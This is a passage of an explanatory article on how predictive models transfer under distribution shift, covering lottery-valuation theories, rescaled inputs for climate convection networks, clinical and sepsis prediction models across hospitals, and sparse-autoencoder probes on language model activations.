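Andrews and colleagues then trained each model on one group and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs. Let f_A be the rule that a method fits to group A, and e_B(f) the root-mean-square error of a rule f in group B. They report three quantities:

- The transfer error is e_B(f_A).
- The normalised transfer error is e_B(f_A) divided by the lowest error that any of the methods achieves in B when fitted to B itself.
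- The transfer deterioration is e_B(f_A) / e_B(f_B), the cost of not refitting the same method in B.

Normalising matters because some groups are far harder to predict than others. Prospect theory's raw error ranged from $0.71 to about $28,000. Deterioration measures the value of new data and can be low for a bad model, if the model is equally bad everywhere. The table gives the 5th and 95th percentiles across pairs:

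| Model | Transfer error ($) | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.6–16.4 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 2.5–16.0 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Kernel regression | 2.8–33.6 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |
| Random forest | 2.7–31.4 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |

The theories' main advantage is that they avoid very large errors. The theories and the black boxes predict almost equally well in the easiest transfers, but the black boxes do much worse in the hardest. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, rarely by much, while its error was sometimes far larger, up to 32.8 times prospect theory's.

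Having fewer parameters may explain a little of why the economic theories transfer better than the black boxes. Expected utility has one parameter, and its upper limits are lower than prospect theory's on the two relative measures, though not on raw error. But the two theories differ much less from each other than from the black boxes. Andrews and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that prospect theory can approximate many of the possible rules for two-prize lotteries, so its success is hard to attribute to inflexibility alone.

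### What the forecast intervals assume

The ranges in the table also serve as forecast intervals for a new group if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that the new group comes from the same process as the 44 observed ones and any of the 45 could equally well have been the unseen one. The future transfer is then a random draw from all ordered pairs of the 45 groups. With n observed groups, a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the pairs contain only observed groups, and at least a fraction τ of those have errors no higher than the observed τ-quantile. The chance that the future error is no higher than this quantile is therefore at least τ(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 90.8% for n = 44 and τ = 0.95. Because the error can fall outside the interval at either end, the interval's coverage is at least 81%.

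Exchangeability fails if, for example, researchers choose where to run experiments based on the results they expect. The 44 groups are also less independent than they look, because 30 come from one study. Treating each of the 14 papers as a single domain gave similar results but lowered the guarantee to about 65%.

Andrews and colleagues also let the new group come from a different distribution. They weight each observed group by ω, its likelihood under the new distribution divided by its likelihood under the old one, and compute weighted percentiles. If every ω lies between 1/Γ and Γ, the guarantee becomes 2τ(n − 1)/(n + Γ²) − 1. It falls to 70% for Γ = 2 and 54% for Γ = 3.

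Analysts rarely know these weights, but they can still compare models. Under each model's own worst-case weights, prospect theory's upper limit is no higher than the random forest's at every percentile from the median up, for any Γ. A stricter test applies the same weights to both models and requires prospect theory to do better whatever the weights are. Prospect theory passes this test from the 86.6th percentile up for normalised error, but only from the 95.4th for raw error, so it narrowly fails at the 95th percentile shown in the table.

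### Why new lotteries favour theory

One study supplied 30 groups, of which 29 valued the same 27 lotteries and the other valued 23 of those. For transfer among these groups, the error intervals were indistinguishable across models. Different people were valuing nearly the same lotteries, which is conditional shift with good overlap. A theory has no advantage there, because its parameters reflect the training group's attitudes just as a random forest's predictions do. Pairs of these groups make up 46% of the 1,892 pairs, so the table probably understates the advantage of theory when the lotteries change.

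Andrews and colleagues illustrate the other case with a model trained on a single lottery, a 50% chance of $10, which people value at $3. The model must then value a lottery that pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise. The correct answer is $11. A decision tree predicts $3, less than the smaller prize, because it has no other valuation to use. Expected utility fits the first valuation with η = 0.42 and predicts $10.87 for the new lottery. Its formula keeps every prediction between the two prizes. (Andrews and colleagues give η as 0.64, which does not reproduce the $3 valuation but leads to nearly the same prediction.)

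Rescaling the data could provide part of this benefit without any theory of risk. If an analyst expresses each valuation as a share of the distance from the lower prize to the higher one, $3 becomes 30%. The tree then predicts 10 + 0.3 × 10 = $13 for the new lottery and is wrong by $2 instead of $8. Andrews and colleagues tested fixed forms and small numbers of parameters together, but they did not try the black boxes with rescaled data, so their results cannot show how much of the advantage rescaling would have provided.

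They did check whether the lotteries explain the gap, by predicting the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's using only facts about the lotteries, such as the average prize. This reduced the mean squared error of the predicted ratio from 2.57 to 0.76. The best single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training data. When the training data came from one of the three groups where it was constant, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's. For all other pairs of training and test groups, the average ratio was 1.4.

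Each training group appears in 43 pairs, so unless the cross-validation kept those pairs together, some of the accuracy may come from recognising the group. But another result supports the same explanation. Training on three groups instead of one, which usually means more varied lotteries, made the random forest's interval considerably narrower, though its upper limit stayed above prospect theory's.

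### Rescaling the inputs of climate models

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are often about 100 km wide, too coarse to represent individual storms. Researchers can train neural networks on finer simulations to predict how storms and other small-scale processes heat and moisten the air at each height. In a warmer climate, the inputs go beyond the range of the training data. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) reports that such networks can overestimate moistening by a factor of five outside that range.

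Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, kept the networks but replaced three inputs with quantities whose distributions should change less as the climate warms. The simplest replacement concerns humidity. Specific humidity, q, is the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. Its upper limit is the saturation value,

q_sat(T, p) = 0.622 · e_sat(T) / p,

where p is the air pressure and e_sat, the vapour pressure at saturation, rises roughly exponentially with temperature T. Relative humidity is approximately q / q_sat. Suppose that the warmest air in training is at 26 °C, that it reaches 34 °C in deployment, and that the pressure is 1,000 hPa, about that at sea level:

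| | Training, 26 °C | Deployment, 34 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Specific humidity at saturation | 20.9 g/kg | 33.1 g/kg |
| Specific humidity when relative humidity is 80% | 16.7 g/kg | 26.5 g/kg |
| Shortfall from saturation when relative humidity is 80% | 4.2 g/kg | 6.6 g/kg |

The warm air contains 26.5 g/kg of vapour, more than any air in training could hold, so a network that uses specific humidity must extrapolate. The air's relative humidity, 80%, is well within the training range. Replacing specific humidity with relative humidity loses no information as long as temperature and pressure remain available, since multiplying relative humidity by q_sat(T, p) gives back the specific humidity. Dropping humidity from the inputs would also have removed the unfamiliar values, but it would have removed all information about how moist the air is.

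The last row shows why a physically meaningful quantity may still be a bad choice. The shortfall from saturation also measures dryness, and together with temperature it contains the same information as relative humidity, but it grows with warming. Beucler and colleagues found that it shifted slightly more than specific humidity did.

Temperature is still out of range in this example, so they replaced it with plume buoyancy. This is the upward acceleration of air lifted from near the surface, roughly g(T_parcel − T)/T, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, T_parcel is the temperature of the lifted air and T that of its surroundings. Warming raises both temperatures, so their difference changes less. To estimate it, they assume that the lifted air keeps its moist static energy, h = L_v q + c_p T + gz, where L_v is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, c_p is the heat capacity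 of air and z is height. The buoyancy is then

B = g(h_surface − h_sat) / (κ c_p T), with κ = 1 + L_v² q_sat / (R_v c_p T²),

where h_sat is the energy that the surrounding air would have if saturated and R_v is the gas constant of water vapour.

The third input is the latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries upwards. Evaporation depends on wind and on how far the air near the surface is from saturation. Beucler and colleagues divided the flux by L_v times that shortfall, which leaves a quantity roughly proportional to wind speed and air density.

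They measured the shift in each input with the Hellinger distance, which is 0% for identical distributions and 100% for distributions with no overlap. These figures compare two simulations of a planet covered by ocean, with surface temperatures 8 °C apart:

| Original input | Replacement | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific humidity at 600 hPa | Relative humidity | 35.1% | 8.2% |
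| Temperature at 850 hPa | Plume buoyancy | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Temperature at 150 hPa | Plume buoyancy | 33.5% | 42.2% |
| Latent heat flux | Flux divided by shortfall | 14.5% | 9.9% |

Buoyancy increased the shift at 150 hPa, high in the atmosphere. Subtracting each temperature from the near-surface temperature gave a closer match at 850 hPa (6.2%) but a worse one at 150 hPa (53.7%), and it harmed predictions outside the tropics. Matching the distribution of one variable is therefore only a rough guide to which transformation will help. The order of testing also mattered, because replacing temperature alone seemed to make transfer worse, and it helped only once relative humidity was in use.

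### From a cold climate to a warm one

Beucler and colleagues trained linear regressions and neural networks on the cold ocean planet. They tested them there, on the warm ocean planet, and on a cold planet with Earth's continents. The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴:

| Model | Inputs | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Original | 288 | 759 | 242 |
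| Linear regression | Rescaled | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Neural network | Original | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Neural network | Rescaled | 169 | 422 | 297 |

This comparison separates the effect of rescaling the inputs from the effect of the number of parameters. The linear regression has about 7,800 coefficients, and the network has 122,872 parameters. With the original inputs, the linear regression had about a third of the network's error on the warm planet. Rescaling the network's inputs reduced its error more than switching to the linear regression did, to within about 16% of the 363 achieved by a network trained on the warm planet. On the planet with continents, however, the linear regression with the original inputs had a lower error than the rescaled network. The lowest error there, 224, came from combining rescaling with dropout (which randomly disables parts of a network during training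 to prevent overfitting) and a related technique.

Physical rescaling made predictions worse in one test, where networks trained on the cold planet with continents were applied to the cold ocean planet. The error was 247 with the original inputs and 312 with the rescaled ones. Both planets were cold, so there was no warming for the rescaling to correct. The latent-heat transformation also works less well over land, where evaporation is not tied to saturation in the same way, so the networks may have learned a relation from it that did not hold over the ocean.

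Transfer from the warm ocean planet to the cold one was easier than the reverse. The network with original inputs had an error of 386, a little over twice that of a network trained in the cold, compared with about six times in the other direction. This makes sense if the moist, warm climate covers much of the cold one's range.

These tests used some knowledge of warmer climates, because Beucler and colleagues ranked the candidate transformations by how well networks trained in the cold predicted a climate 4 °C warmer. They then confirmed the ranking at 8 °C and in other atmospheric models. Rescaling also helped when networks trained on both climates, giving the lower error in about 95% of comparisons, so it does more than restore overlap. With relative humidity and buoyancy, a network also doesn't have to learn how saturation depends on temperature.

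### Learned rescaling and tests in a running model

Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, tried to learn a transformation instead of designing one. Their network converts the temperature and moisture at each height into three new numbers. It uses only two of them for its predictions, and the third holds information that differs between climates but is needed to reconstruct the inputs. Training penalises the network for poor reconstruction, for wrong predictions in the cooler climate, and for differences between the two climates in the distributions of the two numbers used for prediction. It needs inputs from the warmer climate but no outcomes, which makes this a case of domain adaptation. They measured R², the share of variation explained, averaged over five groups of outputs:

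| Inputs | Training climate | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned transformation | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The learned transformation had an advantage because its training included inputs from the warmer climate. Its results also varied more between training runs than those with relative humidity and buoyancy. Liu and O'Gorman warn that hand-made transformations may discard useful information. This risk is more serious when buoyancy replaces temperature, because specific humidity is then much harder to recover. The two physical variables still restored almost half of the accuracy lost with the original inputs, without any data from the warmer climate.

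Beucler and colleagues tested their networks on stored simulation data, where a wrong prediction does not affect later inputs. Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, ran their network inside a global atmosphere model, where its output at each 15-minute step affected its inputs at the next. The network replaced a physical scheme for deep convection that is inactive in about 90% of air columns. The researchers added a second network that estimates whether convection occurs and sets the output to zero if it probably does not. This on-off switch is a fixed form taken from theory, and it removed a large excess of high cloud.

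Tests on stored data did not settle whether the switch was useful. Without it, the newly trained network had the lowest error on individual columns, but the heating and moistening it predicted were too strong when averaged by latitude. In five-year simulations, its cloud errors were at least as large as an older network's. Germain and colleagues also report that using relative humidity instead of specific humidity improved the simulations in a warmer climate. A network trained on data from the warmer climate performed about equally well in both climates, which fits the earlier finding that transfer is easier from warm to cold.

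## What happens when clinical models move to new hospitals and record systems?

Relative humidity helped the climate networks because it stayed within its training range when the air warmed, but hospital records can leave their training range overnight when a hospital changes its record system. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the system in its intensive care units, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045.

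### A change of record system

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used this event to compare ways of representing the same records from MIMIC-III, a research database. MIMIC-III hides treatment dates to protect patients' privacy, so researchers had trained and tested their models on a random mix of years. Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the year of each stay, which let them train on earlier years and test on later ones, as a hospital would have to.

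They selected 21,877 stays of at least 36 hours. The inputs were sex, race, and 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours. The models predicted whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would exceed three days. Nestor and colleagues tried four representations of the 181 items:

- Raw items keep the codes of the record system.
- Principal components reduce the raw items to 68 weighted sums.
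- Automatic groups merge items whose written descriptions match the same entry in a standard medical vocabulary.
- Clinical concepts are 68 groups that experts defined by hand, converting the units and averaging the values. One concept covers both codes for heart rate, and another combines three ways of measuring blood glucose.

For each test year from 2003, they trained on all earlier years. The table gives the ROC-AUC for predicting death. The largest drop is the difference between the first test year and the worst later one:

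| Model | Average, raw items | Average, clinical concepts | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that models missing values) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For long stays, the concepts cut the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03.

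Models trained on raw items before the change relied on columns that were empty for every patient after it. Patients' illnesses may not have changed, so the main problem was the lack of overlap between the data recorded before and after the change. Merging the items restored the overlap. This is a mechanistic transformation rather than a causal selection because it required no judgement about which items cause death.

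Most models using raw items did not recover quickly even when retrained on data that included stays from the new system, and GRU-D began to recover only after about two years. The automatic methods were less reliable than the experts. Principal components did worse than the raw items, while automatic groups helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but not the other two models.

Testing on a random mix of years would have hidden much of the problem. On that mix, the random forest scored 0.82 with raw items and 0.86 with concepts, a difference of 0.04, compared with a difference of 0.09 in the year-by-year test.

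The experts knew the codes of both systems when they defined the concepts. A hospital could also match the codes on the day it switches, because matching doesn't require data on patient outcomes. But the matching has to be redone for each pair of systems, and it can't replace a measurement that the new system no longer records.

### When predictions change the treatment

A feature can also become misleading in the same hospital, with the same codes, if the predictions change who gets treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. One system learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients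 with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other patients.

Asthma itself makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a strict selection of causes would keep it. The missing variable is treatment, which asthma influences and which in turn affects survival. If an admission policy based on the model changes who gets treatment, the death rate among patients with asthma changes too. Here are some invented figures for a hospital where 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma:

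| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate under existing care | 6% | 11% |
| Predicted risk, model with asthma | 6% | 11% |
| Predicted risk, model without asthma | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Death rate if sent home | 25% | 15% |

Suppose the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. With the first model, that includes all the patients with asthma, and their death rate rises from 6% to 25%. Using the model has caused a conditional shift. If analysts retrain it on the new outcomes, it will predict 25% and the hospital will admit these patients again. Their death rate will then fall, and the next version will again predict a risk low enough to send them home.

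Dropping asthma as an input prevents this reversal, but a model using the other inputs would still incorrectly predict low risk for a patient with asthma and otherwise mild signs. Adding treatment as an input would solve the problem in principle. But if nearly all patients with asthma received intensive care, the records contain little information about what happens to them without it.

Caruana and colleagues suggest using medical knowledge to remove asthma's effect or make it positive. This is easiest if experts can read the model. Theirs adds up separate terms,

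g(E[Y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where g converts the probability of death to the scale of the sum. An expert can plot each fⱼ as a curve and redraw it. On data covering 14,199 patients and 46 features, this model had a ROC-AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Such scores cannot reveal the asthma problem, because the test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients.

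Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same explanation. A missing result for blood urea nitrogen, a common blood test, also lowered it, probably because doctors seldom order the test for patients who look healthy. A model with this pattern would underestimate risk at a hospital that rarely runs the test.

The harm to patients with asthma was predicted rather than observed. The project's leaders did not deploy its most accurate models, which were neural networks, because they could not check them for similar patterns. Whether the pattern is a mistake also depends on what the model is used for. According to *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), the original model is good enough for health insurance but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients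 will die under existing care, which the model predicts correctly.

### Inputs that record clinicians' actions

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a model with a related weakness. In 2018 Epic, which sells hospital record software, released a logistic regression that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis throughout their stay. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection, so it could score well by detecting their suspicion.

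Epic had reported a ROC-AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.63 over 38,455 hospitalisations. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and used orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that clinicians suspected it. Their baseline model had no access to such orders. It used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits:

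| Predictions included | Epic model, ROC-AUC | Epic model, sepsis cases flagged | Epic model, correct alerts | Baseline, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | – |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Before any of the orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

Before clinicians acted, 5% of the Epic model's alerts were correct, about the same as if it had picked patients at random. A warning would have been most useful then, since in 85% of sepsis cases the first order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

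The baseline never used orders, but its ROC-AUC still fell by 0.09 between the last two rows, so predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model. The Epic model's ROC-AUC fell by 0.15, and the additional 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much that model depended on clinicians' actions. The baseline, which left out those inputs, did not provide a useful early warning either, because it was hardly better than guessing.

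Kamran and colleagues gave each stay its highest score up to the cut-off, which may have lowered both models' figures. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. If scores from the whole stay counted for patients without sepsis, those patients had far more chances to reach a high score. Comparing the two models is therefore safer than relying on either figure alone.

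Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses boosted trees and which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | ROC-AUC before sepsis | ROC-AUC before clinicians' first order | Score that flags 60% of cases | Correct alerts at that score |
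|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The first version, running in the background at the same sites, had ROC-AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version did better at every site, and its performance fell only slightly when the test excluded predictions made after clinicians' first order. But these figures leave out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, because the second version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

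Better inputs may explain some of the improvement, but Epic also changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis in the training data and the amount of local tuning. The inputs also still include clinicians' actions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), lists medication and procedures alongside age, diagnoses, laboratory values and vital signs. When they tested the second version using only predictions from before the first lactate order, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Losing information would be unlikely to cause that rise by itself, so the restriction probably changed the mix of patients too.

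The outcome also depends partly on what clinicians do. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts these orders can therefore make its own prediction come true. The rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals adopted the second version, but they had already been using alerts from the first, so this comparison cannot show how alerts affect the rate.

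### Labels, prevalence and the mix of patients

According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), validations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model have produced ROC-AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. That version has fixed coefficients, so differences in its design cannot explain the range.

Definitions of sepsis explain some of it. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from an institute at the researchers' own university, reports that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis by when clinicians intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Dutta and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They applied one model, which they had trained on the Sepsis-3 definition,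 to 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts health system and scored the same predictions against three definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | ROC-AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

Changing the definition of sepsis shifted the ROC-AUC by up to 0.09 for the same patients and inputs. Even a consistent definition may identify sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria.

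The last column covers calibration, which is separate from discrimination. The ROC-AUC measures discrimination, or how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the patients it assigns a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk. SEP-1 had the best discrimination and the worst calibration.

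These calibration errors are larger than they look. An error of 0.05 is five percentage points, which is more than the 2.9% of visits that involved sepsis, whereas a model that gave every patient the average risk would have an error of zero. All three errors could arise if the scores averaged about 8% and were too high at every level, since 8% is about 5, 6 and 7 points above the three rates of sepsis. If so, calibration differs between the definitions mainly because the rate of sepsis does. Dutta and colleagues warn users not to read a score of 60 as a 60% risk.

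A change in prevalence can ruin calibration without affecting discrimination. Suppose a model is well calibrated in Oregon, where 7.1% of visits involved sepsis, and MetroHealth differs only in its lower rate of 2.2%. This is pure label shift, so the odds of sepsis shrink by the same factor for every patient. A predicted risk of 30% should be 11%, but the ranking of patients stays the same.

Prevalence also affects what share of alerts are correct. MetroHealth had a higher ROC-AUC than Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the same proportions of sick and healthy patients were flagged, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be correct instead of 20%. Hospitals can fix both problems without new features by recalibrating the scores and choosing their own alert threshold. The threshold at which the second version flagged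 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a single threshold would have worked very differently from one system to another.

The mix of patients also affects discrimination. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the ROC-AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of these involved sepsis. These patients are easy to rank below seriously ill ones, which raises the overall figure. This may partly explain the high scores at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median visit lasted 0.2 days, compared with 0.9 in Michigan and 1.25 in Oregon. A nine-hospital study of the model's first version, summarised in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found worse performance where more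 patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

### Small clinical sets and the full record

To find out whether a small set of clinical predictors transfers better, researchers need to train one model on it and another on the full record, then test both at the same outside hospitals. Recent studies often omit part of this comparison. In *Interpretable machine learning for multiclass trajectory prediction in cardiovascular-kidney-metabolic syndrome stage* (2026), cutting the predictors from 60 to six lowered ROC-AUC by less than 0.02 for every type of model in the development data. The six-predictor models then had moderate discrimination in an outside group of 291 patients, but we can't tell from that result whether the other 54 predictors would have improved or worsened performance there.

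*Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients* (2025) has the same limitation. Its external test used only the eight features that mattered most in the training database, on the reasoning that success with so few would suggest the model had found real clinical patterns. That is reasonable, but the full set might have succeeded too. Both studies also chose their features by statistical importance, so they provide better evidence about using fewer features than about using clinical knowledge to choose them.

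*Stability-Driven Osteoporosis Screening* (2026) tested several small feature sets on the same outside hospital records. The sets ranged from age alone to age combined with medications and either smoking or sex. Accuracy was mostly between 73% and 77%, and no set was best on every measure. The study did not test a model using the full record.

Comparisons of larger and smaller feature sets on the same patients have produced mixed results. The Epic model performed slightly better than Kamran and colleagues' baseline before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but worse before clinicians acted. In Nastl and Hardt's hospital tasks, models using the full record predicted at least as well as those using only features selected as causal. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared machine-learning models with fixed clinical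 scores across the departments of one institution. The fixed scores ranked patients less well in departments where their few variables were less informative, while the machine-learning models were more stable. Part of that advantage may come from the machine-learning models having been trained on local data, unlike the fixed scores.

A fair comparison would need to report discrimination and calibration separately, because a different set could win on each. Suppose 5% of patients have sepsis in two hospitals, and the second prescribes antibiotics more freely:

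| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who are on antibiotics | 60% | 60% |
| Other patients who are on antibiotics | 10% | 30% |
| Sepsis rate among patients on antibiotics | 24% | 9.5% |
| ROC-AUC of a model that uses only antibiotics | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Average risk that this model predicts | 5% | 9.1% |

A model without antibiotics or any other input predicts 5% for everyone. Its average prediction is correct in both hospitals, but it cannot rank patients, so its ROC-AUC is 0.5 in both. The model with antibiotics still ranks patients better in the new hospital, but its average prediction is almost twice the actual average risk. If the new hospital has some recent outcomes, it can keep antibiotics as an input and recalibrate the predictions. Without those outcomes, it has to choose between better ranking and more accurate risk estimates.

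## Do features found by studying a language model's mechanisms make more reliable detectors?

Language models are an unusually good setting for testing causal features because researchers can record every number a model computes, change any of those numbers, and see what happens to the output. Hospital records, by contrast, leave out many causes of a patient's illness.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. In each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations, often about 4,000 of them. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict, for example, whether a request is harmful or whether the model's answer will be correct. It is usually a logistic regression, which predicts the probability σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.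 Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

Analysts can give the probe either all the activations in a layer or a few features that researchers identified by studying how the model works. Here, "domain" means a source, style or length of text.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single activations are hard to interpret. Many researchers assume that each concept has its own direction, and that a token's activations are roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. A model could then represent far more concepts than it has activations, as long as only a few occur at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to recover these concepts:

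1. An encoder multiplies the activations x by a matrix, adds constants and sets small or negative results to zero. This gives a much longer list h, whose entries are called latents. Most of them are zero for any one token.
2. A decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Wh + b. Each column of W, the dictionary, is the direction of one latent.
3. Training adjusts both parts to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero latents), so λ is the price of each active latent.

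Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, often using another language model. Training uses no labels and includes no check of whether a latent affects the model's output.

### Latents against raw activations

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Google's Gemma-2-9B model. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. Their baselines applied logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost or a small neural network to the raw activations.

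One study simulated an analyst who picks the method with the best ROC-AUC on validation data. When sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes were added to the options, the analyst chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average gain when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

Earlier work had favoured SAE probes that combine latents from every token in a text. The summary *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by two of the same researchers, reports that combining tokens raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baselines from 2.2% to 19.6% when the baselines saw only the last token. When the baselines also combined tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

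To study covariate shift, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on 300 altered examples per task. They translated the text in three tasks, and in three others changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. For the last two, which test grammar and logical entailment, they used existing harder versions. Logistic regression on all the activations generally transferred better than an SAE probe.

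One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with English text in training and French text in deployment. The table shows how well four single latents did. A language model had ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task:

| What the latent responds to, by its description | Relevance rank | ROC-AUC, English | ROC-AUC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
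| Indoor locations and times of day | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Scientific equipment | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The most relevant latent was perfect in English but did not respond to the French phrase. The latent with the least relevant description did slightly better in French. Translation did not change the right answer for any text, but it changed how the answer related to the most relevant latent. As with smoking and age in the diabetes example, a rule that is stable given all the inputs can be unstable given only some of them.

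Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing the latents that looked irrelevant. Cutting eight latents to the single most relevant one raised out-of-domain ROC-AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and did not help on a third. These gains were small compared with the loss from the shift, so spurious latents were only a minor part of the problem.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar results from Google DeepMind in 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to recognise users' harmful intent, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different wording added. They expected probes that used a few latents to transfer better than probes that used all the activations, because a smaller probe has less capacity to learn spurious correlations.

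Instead, a linear probe on all the activations generalized better than a probe on about 20 latents. Both were nearly perfect in-domain, but out-of-domain the linear probe stayed nearly perfect while the 20-latent probe did clearly worse. A probe with one latent could not fit the training data well.

To find out whether the SAE had lost information, they trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations x̂ as well. Subtracting the losses they report from the scores of the ordinary probe gives roughly these values:

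| Inputs to the linear probe | ROC-AUC, in-domain | ROC-AUC, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Activations rebuilt by a standard SAE | 0.998 | 0.951 |
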